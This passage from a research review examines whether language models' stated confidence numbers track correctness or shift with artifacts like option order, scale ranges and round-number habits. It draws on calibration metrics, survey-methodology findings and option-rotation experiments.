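# Do language models' confidence numbers reflect knowledge, or list position and question format?

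## How a model reports confidence and how the report is scored

A large language model is a program that continues text. When asked a question, it produces an answer, and when asked how sure it is, it produces a number such as 95 or a phrase such as "highly likely". Researchers call this number or phrase the model's verbalized confidence. It takes little computation to obtain and is available from any model that produces text, including commercial models whose makers keep the inner workings private.

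People and software act on such numbers. Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, had in mind a system that passes its least confident answers to an expert. Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, add declining to answer and handing the question to a stronger model. For models that take actions on their own, *Proxy Confidence* (2026) describes a gate that commits an action if its score is high and sends it to a human if the score is low. Most of these uses depend on a threshold. If the threshold is 90, an answer reported at 92 gets through and one reported at 88 is stopped. Whoever set the threshold is assuming that the four-point difference is related to the answer, but it may come from the order of the options or the scale named in the request.

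### From the request to the number

A model writes one token at a time. A token is a word, part of a word, or a digit or two. At each step, the model uses all the text so far to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software then picks the most probable token or draws one at random, weighted by the probabilities. It adds that token to the text and repeats the process.

In a typical prompt, Tian and colleagues ask the model for its best guess and the probability, between 0.0 and 1.0, that the guess is right. The model must give the guess on a line that begins "Guess:" and the probability on a line that begins "Probability:". Asked for the capital of Australia, a model might reply "Guess: Canberra" and "Probability: 0.95". Dai and Wang (2026), in *Beyond 0–100*, use the other common form, asking for a whole number between 0 and 100, with 0 defined as no confidence and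 100 as absolute certainty. An equally confident model would end its reply with 95.

The software generates the confidence number, which is one or two tokens long, after the question, the instructions and the answer. It picks the number from probabilities that depend on all of that text. The procedure doesn't guarantee that the number tracks the odds of the answer being right. The software could instead pick a number because people often write it after the word "Probability".

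The model also assigns probability to confidence numbers it doesn't print. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) recovers some of this information by reading the probabilities of the ten digits that could follow "0." and using them to weight an average of the midpoints of the digits' ranges. If 9 has probability 0.7 and 8 has probability 0.3, the most probable digit is 9, while the average is 0.7 × 0.95 + 0.3 × 0.85 = 0.92.

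*How do LLMs Compute Verbal Confidence?* (Kumaran, Conmy and colleagues, 2026) presents evidence that a model assesses its answer as the answer ends and retrieves that assessment when asked for a rating, rather than making it only when asked. The researchers studied open models, chiefly Google's Gemma 3 27B. They gave the model a question and its own earlier answer, followed by a request for a confidence rating. When they copied the internal activations at the line break just after the answer from a low-confidence case into a high-confidence one, the reported confidence fell, although the question and answer stayed the same. In another experiment, they cut the connection between the last position before the number and the text of the question and answer. This changed the printed token about 10% of the time, no more than cutting a connection to an irrelevant position did. Cutting the connection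 to the line break changed it about 21% of the time. These effects are partial, and Kumaran and colleagues call retrieval the dominant route rather than the only one.

Their finding helps show where an artifact can affect reported confidence, because a model's computation at each position can use only the text up to that point. In this experiment the request for confidence came after the answer, so its scale and wording could not affect the assessment stored at the line break. They could affect only how the model turned that assessment into a printed number. A list of options comes before the answer, so its order could affect the assessment itself. In a one-step prompt like that of Tian and colleagues, the instructions come first, so they can affect everything, including the answer.

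### Three kinds of confidence

Verbalized confidence has two main rivals. Token confidence comes from the probabilities that the model assigned to the words of its answer. Sampling agreement comes from putting the same question to the same model several times and counting how often the answers match. Lin, Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents*, compare such methods by the access they require and by their cost, taking one ordinary run of the model as the unit:

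| Kind | Access required | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Verbalized confidence | Text output only | 1 run |
| Token confidence | Token probabilities | 1 run |
| Sampling agreement | Text output only | *k* runs for *k* samples |

Researchers compute token confidence in several ways. Kim and Kang (2026), in *Same Answer, Different Confidence*, take the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens, so that an answer does not score low just because it is long. A two-token answer with probabilities 0.9 and 0.4 gets √(0.9 × 0.4) = 0.6. Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, instead show the model a proposed answer, ask whether it is true or false, and use the probability of "True" as the confidence.

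The probabilities a model assigns to the words of its answer measure how likely the wording is, so a false answer can still score high. Xiong, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Can LLMs Express Their Uncertainty?*, give the example "Chocolate milk comes from brown cows", a false sentence in which each word follows naturally from the last. Token confidence also depends on the text that precedes the answer. Kim and Kang scored identical answers and got an average of 0.149 after the bare question and 0.732 after the prompt that had produced the answers. The probabilities are also often unavailable. According to *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), Google's Gemini returned them at version 2.5 Pro and stopped at 3.0 Pro, and Anthropic's Claude has never returned them.

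Sampling agreement avoids that obstacle. If 7 of 10 repeated answers match the one under assessment, the confidence is 0.7. Free-form answers can be the same but worded differently, such as "Paris" and "It's Paris", so researchers usually have another language model judge which ones match. The cost is modest for one question but adds up over many. *Measuring Black-Box Confidence via Reasoning Trajectories* (2026) puts the cost of ten samples on a medical exam question at about 2 cents with a Gemini model and 6 cents with a Claude model, at May 2026 rates. A deeper problem is that the spread of answers comes from random draws of tokens. Matta and colleagues point out that reading this spread as a degree of belief is an assumption, and usually an unstated one. The method also fails when a model gives nearly the same answer every time, which *Proxy Confidence* reports for deployed frontier agents.

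### Calibration and discrimination

Calibration is the match between stated confidence and the share of answers that are right. Of all the answers to which a well-calibrated model attaches 80%, 80% are right. The usual summary is the expected calibration error, or ECE. To compute it, researchers sort the answers into bins of similar confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, giving fuller bins more weight:

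$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\bigl|\,\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\,\bigr|$$

Here *N* is the number of answers, *n_b* is the number in bin *b*, acc(*b*) is the share of those that are right, and conf(*b*) is their average confidence. A perfect score is zero. For example, a model gives 100 answers. It reports 90% confidence for 60 of them, of which 48 are right, and 70% for the other 40, of which 26 are right. Its accuracy is 0.80 in the first bin and 0.65 in the second, so the gaps are 0.10 and 0.05, and the ECE is 0.6 × 0.10 + 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.08.

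ECE depends somewhat on how the answers are binned. Kadavath and colleagues put equal numbers of answers in each bin. Dai and Wang use bins of equal width and warn that the estimate becomes unreliable when a model mostly reports a few round values, leaving most bins empty. Small differences in ECE between studies therefore mean little.

Discrimination is how well the confidence number separates right answers from wrong ones. The standard measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. *What LLM Forecasters Know but Don't Say* (2026) explains it as a bet that, when one right answer and one wrong answer are drawn at random, the right one has the higher confidence. AUROC is the fraction of these bets that win, with a tie counting as half a win. A score of 1 means that every right answer has higher confidence than every wrong one, and 0.5 is no better than chance.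 The 100 answers above have a respectable ECE but an AUROC of only 0.59.

A model can have a perfect ECE and an AUROC no better than chance. Suppose a model reports 95 after every answer and is right on 950 of 1,000 questions. All the answers fall in the same bin, where average confidence and accuracy are both 0.95, so the ECE is zero. Each of the 950 × 50 = 47,500 pairs of a right and a wrong answer is a tie, so the AUROC is 0.5. A user can't filter out the 50 errors with this confidence number, because a threshold of 90 accepts every answer and a threshold of 96 rejects every answer, including the 950 right ones.

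Matta and colleagues show that the same holds for any constant equal to the model's overall accuracy. Xiong and colleagues found something close to this in practice when they ran OpenAI's GPT-4 on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, with instructions to reason step by step. The model was right 93.6% of the time and gave 100% confidence on every problem. Its ECE was 0.064, a very good score that is just the difference between its confidence and its accuracy.

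Calibration also depends on which questions the model is asked. On harder questions, where the model that always reports 95% confidence is right 60% of the time, its ECE rises to 0.35 even though its behaviour has not changed. A low ECE on one benchmark may therefore mean only that the model's usual confidence number happens to match its accuracy on that benchmark.

The opposite failure, poor calibration with good discrimination, is less serious. Suppose a model reports 60 after every right answer and 50 after every wrong one. The numbers are badly off if taken literally, but the AUROC is 1, and anyone with a batch of marked answers can work out that 60 means right and 50 means wrong. AUROC depends only on the order of the reports, so relabelling them in this way doesn't change it. Relabelling can't help the always-95 model either, because that model gives right and wrong answers the same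 number. Discrimination is therefore the better guide to whether the number carries information, while ECE is relevant to whether a user can take the number literally.

Verbalized confidence often separates correct from incorrect answers less well than sampling agreement does. Matta and colleagues tested a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model on 1,500 short factual questions and found an AUROC of 0.559 for verbalized confidence, 0.596 for the probability of "True", and 0.825 for agreement over sixteen samples. *Measurement Validity and Representation Dynamics of Confidence Signals in Large Language Models* (2026) finds that sampling agreement separates easy from hard cases about twice as well as verbalized confidence but takes roughly ten times the compute. It recommends against routing cases on verbalized confidence alone.

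### Knowledge and artifact

A confidence report depends on knowledge if it changes with the chance of being right, and on an artifact if it changes when the question and options are the same but the order of the options, the scale or the wording is different. A report can depend on both. Suppose a model reports 95 on easy questions and 80 on hard ones, and rewording the request lowers both by 5 points. The 15-point difference between easy and hard questions reflects knowledge, and the 5-point drop is an artifact. It is therefore useful to measure how much of the variation in the reports comes from each.

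A model would have "knowledge" in this sense even if it had only learned which kinds of question are hard. Kadavath and colleagues acknowledged that a model they trained to predict its own success might be learning how hard questions are in general, rather than what it can answer itself. The distinction may not matter much to a user who wants to know whether to trust an answer.

The way a question is presented can change a model's answer as well as its reported confidence. If the model picks a different option after the options are reshuffled, its chance of being right may have changed too, and some change in confidence would then be appropriate. Researchers who record only the confidence number cannot distinguish this appropriate change from an artifact of the presentation.

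### Early history, 2022 to 2023

Lin, Hilton and Evans (2022), in *Teaching models to express their uncertainty in words*, reported what they believed to be the first language model to state calibrated confidence in its own answers. Expecting this to take training, they fine-tuned GPT-3, an OpenAI model with 175 billion parameters, on about 10,000 addition and subtraction problems, each labelled with the model's success rate on that type of problem. They then tested it on other kinds of arithmetic and scored it by the mean squared difference between stated confidence and outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong), so lower is better. On questions with several correct answers, it scored 0.220, against 0.374 for token confidence and 0.341 for a constant guess. On multiplication and division, it did no better than the constant guess (0.155 against 0.153). They also noticed that the model seemed to state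 a confidence number only if that exact number had appeared in training, which looks in hindsight like an early sign of an artifact.

Kadavath and colleagues, at Anthropic, measured confidence using the model's probabilities rather than numbers it printed. Their largest models, of up to 52 billion parameters, were well calibrated on multiple-choice questions, and calibration improved with size. But this result required the model to see lettered options and answer with a letter, and replacing one option with "none of the above" hurt both accuracy and calibration.

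A year later Tian and colleagues argued that asking a chat model for its confidence was enough. Developers tune such models on human ratings of their replies (reinforcement learning from human feedback), and there was evidence that this tuning worsens the calibration of the models' underlying probabilities. Tian and colleagues found that the stated numbers were often better calibrated than those probabilities, with the ECE frequently cut by about half. GPT-4's ECE fell from 0.078 to 0.024 on trivia questions, but only from 0.219 to 0.201 on science exam questions. Many of the models did not expose token probabilities, so the researchers estimated them from ten sampled answers. For those models, they were therefore comparing stated confidence with agreement among samples. Stated confidence was better calibrated, but GPT-4's sampled estimates scored slightly higher on trivia by the paper's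 measure of ranking.

Weeks later, Xiong and colleagues reached a more pessimistic conclusion. Averaged over eight datasets, most of them reasoning tasks, GPT-4's stated confidence had an ECE of 0.18 and an AUROC of 0.627. GPT-3's AUROC was 0.513, barely above chance. Agreement over five samples worked much better in some cases, raising GPT-3.5's AUROC on GSM8K from 0.548 to 0.927. The conflict with Tian and colleagues is probably smaller than it looks, since they mostly measured calibration on factual recall, while Xiong and colleagues put more weight on discrimination in reasoning. Dai and Wang report higher AUROCs for newer models, between 0.74 and 0.88 for six models including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, though on a different mix of questions.

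Xiong and colleagues also found that most of the confidence numbers fell between 80 and 100, usually on multiples of five, much like the numbers people give when they say how sure they are. They suggested that the models might be imitating how people express confidence.

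## What survey research found about order, effort and rating scales

Survey researchers have known since the 1940s that people's answers can shift when an interviewer reorders the options. Later experiments showed that changing the numbers on a scale can also shift answers. If models imitate how people express confidence, as Xiong and colleagues suggested, they may have picked up some of the same habits. How likely that is depends on what causes each habit in people. A model can learn a habit from its training text if the cause is a custom of speech, but not if the cause is boredom late in a long interview.

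### Satisficing

The best-known explanation for these shifts is satisficing, Herbert Simon's word for settling on an acceptable solution instead of searching for the best one. The psychologist Jon Krosnick developed it into a theory of survey answers in 1991. A careful respondent interprets the question, searches memory, forms a judgment from what comes to mind, and reports it. In weak satisficing, people take all four steps carelessly and stop at the first acceptable answer. In strong satisficing, they skip the search and the judgment and give an answer that merely looks reasonable.

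According to Holbrook, Krosnick and colleagues (2007), in *Response Order Effects in Dichotomous Categorical Questions Presented Orally*, satisficing depends on how difficult the question is and on the person's ability and motivation to answer it carefully. The theory predicts that people who satisfice will tend to choose the first reasonable option on a list, agree with statements the interviewer reads out, prefer the status quo to change, say "don't know", and give similar ratings to very different things. The last of these closely resembles the behavior of the model that reports 95 after every answer.

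The evidence for motivation is weaker than the evidence for ability. *Satisficing*, an early test of the theory, found more of these shortcuts among people with less cognitive sophistication, but not among people who cared little about the topic.

### Lists that people read and lists that they hear

Krosnick and Alwin (1987), in *An Evaluation of a Cognitive Theory of Response-Order Effects in Survey Measurement*, used an experiment in the 1984 General Social Survey, a national interview survey in the United States. Interviewers showed people a card listing 13 qualities and asked which three were the most desirable in a child. The analysis covers 905 people who saw the standard order and 446 who saw it reversed. Qualities did better near the top of the card:

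| Quality | Chosen when among the first three | Chosen when among the last three |
|---|---|---|
| Is honest | 65.7% | 48.4% |
| Is considerate of others | 39.5% | 24.9% |
| Has good manners | 26.4% | 10.1% |
| Is a good student | 16.4% | 6.5% |

Honesty came first under both orders, but good manners fell from fifth place to eleventh when it moved from the top of the card to the bottom. Order made almost no difference when people then named the three least important qualities, but by then they knew the list and it was three items shorter. The effects were generally larger among people with less education and smaller vocabularies, as the theory predicts. People were not assigned to the two orders fully at random, and those who saw the standard order were better educated. Krosnick and Alwin argue that this probably made the order effect look smaller than it was.

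Although the order affected people's answers, the answers still reflected what they valued. Krosnick and Alwin found the same underlying contrast under both orders, between people who prize self-direction and people who prize conformity, and each quality was related to that contrast to the same degree under either order.

When people hear the options, the advantage moves to the end of the list. Holbrook and colleagues analysed 548 experiments from Gallup telephone surveys conducted between 1995 and 2000. Each question had two options, and a random half of the respondents heard them in each order. The last option gained significantly in 19.2% of the experiments and the first in 1.8%. Across all 548, an option gained an average of 2.19 percentage points by coming last. The effect was 2.89 points among people who had not finished high school and 0.57 among those with some college education.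 It was also larger when the question was hard to follow.

Satisficing theory explains both directions by which options people think about most. People reading a card think hardest about the first few options, looking mainly for reasons to accept them, and still have those options in mind when they reach the later ones. Listeners can't do this because the interviewer moves straight on to the second option. They think about the last option because the interviewer pauses only after reading it. Holbrook and colleagues found some support for this account in question wording. Some questions began with what sounded like a complete question, such as how the listener felt about President Clinton, before giving the options. This let people start thinking early, and the last option's advantage was about 1.5 points smaller than in questions that told people to wait for the full list.

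Tiredness may also contribute. The effect grew by about 0.03 points with each preceding question in the interview, or 1.8 points after sixty questions. But Holbrook and colleagues found no such trend in the 285 experiments that came after twenty or fewer questions.

Other researchers have attributed order effects to memory, since people remember best what they have just heard. Schwarz and Hippler (1990), in *Response alternatives*, doubt that this is the main cause, because order effects occur even in questions with two or three options, which anyone can keep in mind. They also point out that extra thought should help an option only if the person finds it plausible, since thinking longer about an implausible option turns up more objections. Order effects can therefore run in opposite directions in different groups and cancel out in the survey's total.

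Contrast is another proposed cause of order effects. In a German survey from 1970, people were more likely to call noodles or potatoes typically German if rice came before them on the list, because they seemed more German compared with rice.

Of these causes, only contrast applies easily to a model. A model can draw on all the earlier options when it processes a new one, so an extreme option could change how it assesses the next. The interviewer's pace and forgetting have no counterpart, at least in a short list. The whole list is still in the prompt when the model answers, much as a respondent holding a printed card can still see every option. A model could also favour a position for a reason that doesn't apply to people, such as a pattern in its training text in where the right answer tends to appear.

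### How the scale changes the answer

Changing the scale can move answers further than reordering the options. In *Response scales* (1985), Norbert Schwarz and colleagues asked 132 adults how much television they watched a day. Some chose from six categories running from "up to half an hour" to "more than two and a half hours". The others chose from six running from "up to two and a half hours" to "more than four and a half hours". On the first scale, 16.2% reported watching more than two and a half hours, compared with 37.5% on the second.

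Schwarz and Hippler argue that people treat the categories as information, assuming that the researcher knows how much television people watch and has put the typical amount near the middle of the scale. Most people can't recall and add up their viewing time, so they estimate it, starting from the middle of the scale. Two further results support this. The range has more influence when people report on someone else's habits, which they know less well, and the effect disappears when people first look through a programme guide to refresh their memory.

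The range of a rating scale also affects people who read the answers. Experienced physicians were more likely to regard a symptom that occurred "twice a week" as serious if the patient had reported it on a scale of low frequencies.

People can show these effects without being tired or lazy, as long as they interpret a question in the light of the answers offered. A language model also interprets text by its context. If a request for confidence offered categories from "below 90" to "above 99", a model could treat the mid-nineties as typical for the same reason that people treated two hours of television as typical. The result with the programme guide suggests that this effect should be largest on questions to which the model has no firm answer.

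The numbers printed on a scale can also change what its labels mean. *Rating Scales* (Schwarz, Knauper and colleagues, 1991) reports a survey in which 1,032 German adults rated their success in life on an eleven-rung ladder, from "not at all successful" to "extremely successful". A random half saw rungs numbered from 0 to 10, and the rest saw −5 to +5. On the 0 to 10 version, 34% placed themselves on the bottom six rungs, compared with 13% on the −5 to +5 version. With both versions recoded to run from 0 to 10, the averages were 6.4 and 7.3 respectively.

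The effect also appeared when 101 students filled in an anonymous questionnaire, and it was about as strong when they rated their parents as when they rated themselves. Reluctance to give oneself a negative score is therefore probably not the whole explanation. In a third experiment, 22 students read another student's rating of his own success in exams. On average, they guessed that he had failed 1.73 exams if he had marked −3 on a scale starting at −5, and 0.91 if he had marked 2 on a scale starting at 0, although both marks are two points from the bottom. People apparently take 0 at the bottom of a scale to mean an absence of success, and −5 to mean outright failure. *The Numeric Values of Rating Scales* (1994) reports the same pattern in ratings of politicians, by telephone as well as by mail, so the effect doesn't depend on seeing the scale.

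The meaning of negative numbers on a rating scale is a convention of language, which a model could learn from text. Confidence scales are ambiguous in a similar way even without negative numbers. A confidence of 0 could mean that the answer is certainly wrong or that the model is guessing. These are different on a question with four options, because a blind guess is right 25% of the time.

In *Optimal number of response categories in rating scales*, Preston and Colman (2000) asked 149 people, most of them undergraduates, to rate the service in a shop or restaurant. Each person answered the same five questions on scales with 2 to 11 categories and again on a scale from 0 to 100. One to three weeks later, 129 of them repeated the exercise. The correlation between their first and second ratings was 0.88 for two categories, rose to 0.94 for eight and nine, and fell to 0.90 for the scale from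 0 to 100.

The finest scale was therefore slightly less repeatable than a nine-point one, and the difference was statistically significant. It was also no better at predicting people's overall rating of the shop or restaurant, with a correlation of 0.89 for both scales. If anything, that comparison should have favoured the finest scale, because people also gave the overall rating from 0 to 100. A common explanation for such results is that people can distinguish only about seven levels of anything they judge on a single dimension. There is no reason to expect the same limit in a model, but the result is a reason not to assume that an answer on a 101-point scale is as informative as the number of options suggests.

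### Anchors and round numbers

The television viewers had some reason to think the scale was informative, but Tversky and Kahneman (1974) showed that a number can influence an estimate even when it obviously has no bearing on the question. People watched a wheel of fortune stop at 10 or 65 and then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25 among those who saw 10 and 45 among those who saw 65. Tversky and Kahneman proposed that people start from the number in view, the anchor, and adjust too little.

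Adjusting too little from an anchor is a failure of effort or patience, and it is hard to see what that would mean in a model that produces its number in a single step. A simpler explanation could be that the anchor is part of the text from which the model computes its probabilities, and its presence alone makes nearby numbers more probable.

People also round their answers. In *The visual analog rating scale of health-related quality of life*, which analyses people's ratings of their own health on a scale with 100 at the top, 89% of the scores ended in 0 and another 9% in 5. If every final digit were equally common, only 20% would end in 0 or 5. Manski and Molinari (2010) studied the same habit in answers about probabilities, such as the chance of living to a certain age, where people mostly report multiples of 5. They proposed treating each answer as a range, which is wider for people who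 round more coarsely in their other answers. If someone only answers 0, 50 or 100, their 50 may mean anything from 25 to 75.

People may also answer 50 to say that they have no idea, rather than to give a probability. Fischhoff and Bruine de Bruin (1999) investigated why so many people answer exactly 50 to questions about probability, and traced it to the phrase "fifty-fifty", which people use in this sense.

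These rounded answers are the closest human parallels to a model's confidence score of 95. People may give them for at least three reasons: rounding saves effort, it signals that the number is approximate, and round numbers are more common in language. The linguist Bengt Sigurd devised an index of roundness in which powers of ten score highest, followed by their halves and then their quarters. *Familial Sinistrals Avoid Exact Numbers* reports Sigurd's finding that people use higher-scoring numbers more often.

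Survey researchers often emphasise effort and treat rounding as a sign of hasty answers. *Video in Survey Interviews* takes this view and finds that more people rounded at least once in live video interviews than in a web questionnaire. People rounded least with recorded video of an interviewer. These results fit the idea that people hurry when a listener is waiting, but they would also fit a habit of using round numbers in conversation.

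Effort is the least likely of the three reasons to apply to a model, because producing 93 takes it no more work than producing 95. The other two are features of text, so a model trained to predict text should learn both. It may even round only because people do, and not to signal imprecision.

People answering survey questions about probability tend to say 50 when they have no idea, but Xiong and colleagues found that most of the models' reports fell between 80 and 100. If models are imitating people, they may be imitating those who volunteer a confidence number in writing, perhaps mainly when they feel sure, and probably not survey respondents. This is a guess, but it would explain why the numbers are both round and high.

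### Does satisficing explain anything about a model?

*Do LLMs exhibit human-like response biases?* (Tjuatja, Chen and colleagues, 2023) was an early attempt to run these survey experiments on language models. The study used 2,578 pairs of questions, each made up of an opinion question from a long-running American survey panel and an altered version of it. Some alterations were of kinds that shift people's answers, such as reversing the options, adding a middle option, or inviting the respondent to agree with a statement. Others were of kinds that don't affect people's answers, namely mistyped letters, swapped letters, and words with their inner letters scrambled. Nine models, seven based on Meta's Llama 2 and two versions of OpenAI's GPT-3.5, answered every version 50 times.

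None of the nine models reproduced the human pattern on all five kinds of bias, and all of them reacted significantly to some of the misspellings. The largest Llama 2 model without chat training was the most human-like, but misspellings changed its answers to three of the five sets of questions. Llama 2 models tuned on human ratings were less sensitive than the untuned versions to the alterations that move people but more sensitive to the ones that don't, with effects 81% larger on average. The comparison is loose because Tjuatja and colleagues took the human pattern from earlier studies and did not test their own question pairs on people. The models are also several generations old. Even with these limits, the models' reactions to typos do not resemble the behavior of a tired respondent.

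Rupprecht, Ahnert and Strohmaier (2025), in *Prompt Perturbations Reveal Human-Like Biases in Large Language Model Survey Responses*, tested nine newer models on 62 questions from the World Values Survey in 167,400 simulated interviews. All nine favoured the last option. Llama 3.1 8B, the most extreme case, chose the same option more than 20 times as often when it came last as when it came first. Rupprecht and colleagues compare this with people who hear the options read aloud. But the models had the whole list available as text when they answered, and satisficing theory predicts that people who can see the whole list will favour early options. The models also had no interviewer who read too fast and paused at the end, which are the usual reasons for favouring the last option.

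Satisficing theory does better on difficulty and ability. In the same study, most models gave less stable answers on longer scales, and larger models were generally steadier than small ones. The trouble is that this would happen in any system that combines knowledge with a fixed preference for one position. Suppose a model chooses between two options by comparing scores, and the last option always gets a bonus of 0.5. The probability of choosing an option is

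$$P = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(k + b)}}$$

where *k* is how strongly the model's knowledge favours the option and *b* is +0.5 if it comes last and −0.5 if it comes first. When the model knows nothing (*k* = 0), it chooses the option 62% of the time in last place and 38% in first, a gap of 24 points. When it knows a good deal (*k* = 3), the figures are 97% and 92%. The order effect has shrunk to 5 points, as satisficing theory would predict for an easy question, yet the model put in no more effort and no less.

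The remaining factor is motivation, which makes satisficing a theory about effort. Rupprecht and colleagues added a sentence telling the model that the answer was very important to their research. In larger models, it had no effect or slightly reduced refusals. This is a weak test because the added text also told the model not to refuse, and the reported result concerns refusals rather than order effects. Tjuatja and colleagues came closer to testing extra effort by letting the models write out their reasoning before answering, and saw little change. They also found that the models were unlikely to shift significantly on questions where their original answers were uncertain, whereas people shift more when they are less confident.

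For a model that answers at once, "satisficing" seems to be only a new name for a default output. Such a model does the same amount of computation for each word however hard the question is, so it can't fall back on a way of answering that takes less. The term could mean more for models that reason at length first, because the length of their reasoning varies and some may well stop at the first acceptable answer. The theory would then make a testable prediction that the effects of order and scale shrink with more reasoning. If the round numbers and the preference for a position persist however long a model reasons, habits learned from text are the better explanation. The models that Tjuatja and colleagues tested were too early to settle this.

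## The order of options and of confidence labels

When a prompt asks a multiple-choice question and also asks how sure the model is, the term "position effects" can refer to any of three things. The first is the order of the answer options. The second is the order of the confidence labels, if the model chooses from a list such as "very unlikely" to "almost certain", which can run up or down. The third is the placement of the confidence request, which can come before or after the answer, and alone or in a batch with others. A finding about one of these may not hold for another.

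The evidence is strongest for the order of the answer options. This order affects many models' answers, and one careful experiment measures its effect on stated confidence. The evidence on label order comes from questions about attitudes and similarity, so applying it to confidence is an inference. The evidence on the position of the confidence request is only indirect.

### Rotating the options

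If a model answers A and A is correct, the model may know the answer or may favour A. *One Bias Score, Two Factors* (Ok, Park and Lee, 2026) separates these cases with cyclic rotation. The model answers a four-option question four times. Between rounds, the option at D moves to A and the others move down one letter, so each option appears once at each letter. In general, with *K* options numbered from 0, rotation *s* puts option *j* at position (*j* + *s*) mod *K*.

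The researchers record the text of the chosen option, not its letter. If the model's choice changes in any rotation, the question counts as a flip. The flip rate is the share of questions that flip, and computing it doesn't require an answer key.

One of their examples is a school science question that asks which type of energy a radiator gives off, with the options heat, light, solar and electrical. Microsoft's small Phi-3-mini model answered A in all four rotations of the options, which meant heat, then electrical, then solar, then light. A test that used only the original order would have marked it right. The model's probabilities did partly reflect the correct answer. In the three rotations that moved heat away from A, heat still got 44%, 44% and 32% of the probability, and the option at A got the rest.

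Researchers often judge a model's bias by how unevenly its answers fall on A, B, C and D. When the options are rotated through every position, a model that keeps choosing the same option picks each letter once, so only questions on which its answer flips can make the counts uneven. Ok and colleagues show that the standard deviation across letters is exactly the flip rate multiplied by how unevenly the flipping answers fall.

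Two models can answer A equally often even though option order affects twice as many of one model's answers. Suppose a model flips on 20 of 100 questions and always answers A on those 20. If it answers A on 25% of the rest, A makes up 0.8 × 25% + 0.2 × 100% = 40% of its answers. A second model flips on 40 questions and answers A on 62.5% of them. With the same 25% rate on the rest, its share of A answers is also 0.6 × 25% + 0.4 × 62.5% = 40%.

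Ok and colleagues ran 41 open models on up to 12 sets of questions each. The flip rate fell as accuracy rose, with a rank correlation of −0.95, while the unevenness of the flipping answers fell only weakly (−0.33). Some of the link between flip rate and accuracy is arithmetic, because at least one of the four answers to a question that flips must be wrong. A model that is right 95% of the time can therefore flip on at most 20% of questions. But the correlation was still −0.88 on four-option tests where accuracy was at most 75%, which is low enough for every question to flip.

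The gap between the model's two most probable options in the original order is a better clue to the cause. Flips happen mostly when this gap is small. When Ok and colleagues compared a flipping question with a stable one, the flipping question had the smaller gap about 85% of the time. The figure was still 76% among questions the model got wrong in every rotation, so the gap is not just another measure of accuracy.

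These results come from models that always give the most probable answer, so a changed answer must come from the changed order. Commercial models can change their answers when nothing in the prompt has changed. Ok and colleagues therefore put 535 questions from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice exam questions, to three closed GPT models, and compared reordering the options with simply asking again:

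| Model | Answers that changed on repeating | Answers that changed on reordering |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 1.7% | 1.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 6.2% | 6.7% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 16.8% | 21.0% |

Only GPT-6 Luna changed its answers reliably more often when the options were reordered than when the question was repeated unchanged. Ordinary inconsistency could produce much of its 34.2% flip rate over all four rotations, so that rate alone doesn't show severe sensitivity to order. Any study that reorders the options once and counts the changes can't separate order effects from inconsistency unless it also counts the changes on a plain repeat.

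### What option order does to the stated number

These experiments record the models' answers but not their confidence. Xi, Zhang and colleagues (2026) test confidence most directly, in *From Hidden States to Stated Confidence*. They asked Qwen3-14B, an open model from Alibaba that reasons before it answers, 1,502 MMLU questions and had it state its confidence each time. The model saw each question in four rotations of its options and answered each rotation five times, for a total of twenty answers per question.

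The repeats are there to separate the effect of order from random variation. Average confidence over five answers will differ somewhat from one rotation to the next even if order has no effect at all. Xi and colleagues estimate how much variation chance would produce and subtract it:

$$\text{spread} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \max\left(0,\; V_i - \frac{W_i}{5}\right)}$$

Here *N* is the number of questions. For question *i*, *V* is the variance of the average confidences in the different orders, and *W* is the variance of confidence among answers given in the same order. The formula divides *W* by 5 because an average of five answers has a fifth of the variance of a single answer. For example, if a question's average confidences in the four orders are 0.90, 0.86, 0.92 and 0.88, their variance is 0.00067. If single answers in the same order have a standard deviation of 0.042, chance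 accounts for 0.042² / 5 = 0.00035 of that. The remaining 0.00032 corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.018, or a little under two points on a scale from 0 to 100.

The original model's spread across all the questions was also 0.018. The formula turns negative values into zero, so the spread never quite reaches zero on real data. If the noise is roughly normal, a model with this much random variation and no order effect would still have a spread of about 0.010. Taken at face value, the 0.018 means that rotating the options moved Qwen's stated confidence by at most two points on average. Spreads were similar when questions had ten options (0.016) and for another model, Ministral-3-8B (0.011).

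It would be a mistake to conclude that Qwen's confidence number is a good one because order barely affects it. As Xi and colleagues point out, the model says something near 90 after almost every answer. A model that always reports 95 would have an order spread of exactly zero and would tell the user nothing. Their other measurements show how little a small spread proves:

| Source of the confidence number | Spread across orders | Spread across repeats | AUROC |
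|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 0.018 | 0.042 | 0.729 |
| Hidden-state probe on the original model | 0.051 | 0.084 | 0.857 |
| Model retrained on success rates | 0.072 | 0.198 | 0.783 |
| Model retrained on probe scores | 0.036 | 0.088 | 0.854 |

The probe is a simple classifier that estimates from the model's internal activations whether the model's answer is right. Its scores changed almost three times as much across orders as the model's own confidence numbers did, but they separated right answers from wrong ones much better.

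For the last row of the table, Xi and colleagues took replies the model had written, replaced the confidence numbers with the probe's scores, and trained the model's base version on the result. For the row above, they used the model's success rates over repeated attempts instead of the probe's scores. They report that training on probe scores halves the dependence on order, but this is relative to training on success rates (0.036 against 0.072). The dependence is twice that of the original model. Part of the difference between the two retrained models is also noise, because by the same rough calculation, with no order effect, the model trained on probe scores would score about 0.02 and the one trained on success rates about 0.05.

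The spread is also an imperfect measure of artifact because it compares the model's confidence in whichever answer it chose each time. If the model chose a different answer, its confidence may have changed appropriately. To isolate the artifact, a researcher would have to keep the rated answer the same while moving the options.

Xi and colleagues also sorted the questions by whether the model's most common answer changed with the order. The table gives the original model's results beside those of the model retrained on probe scores:

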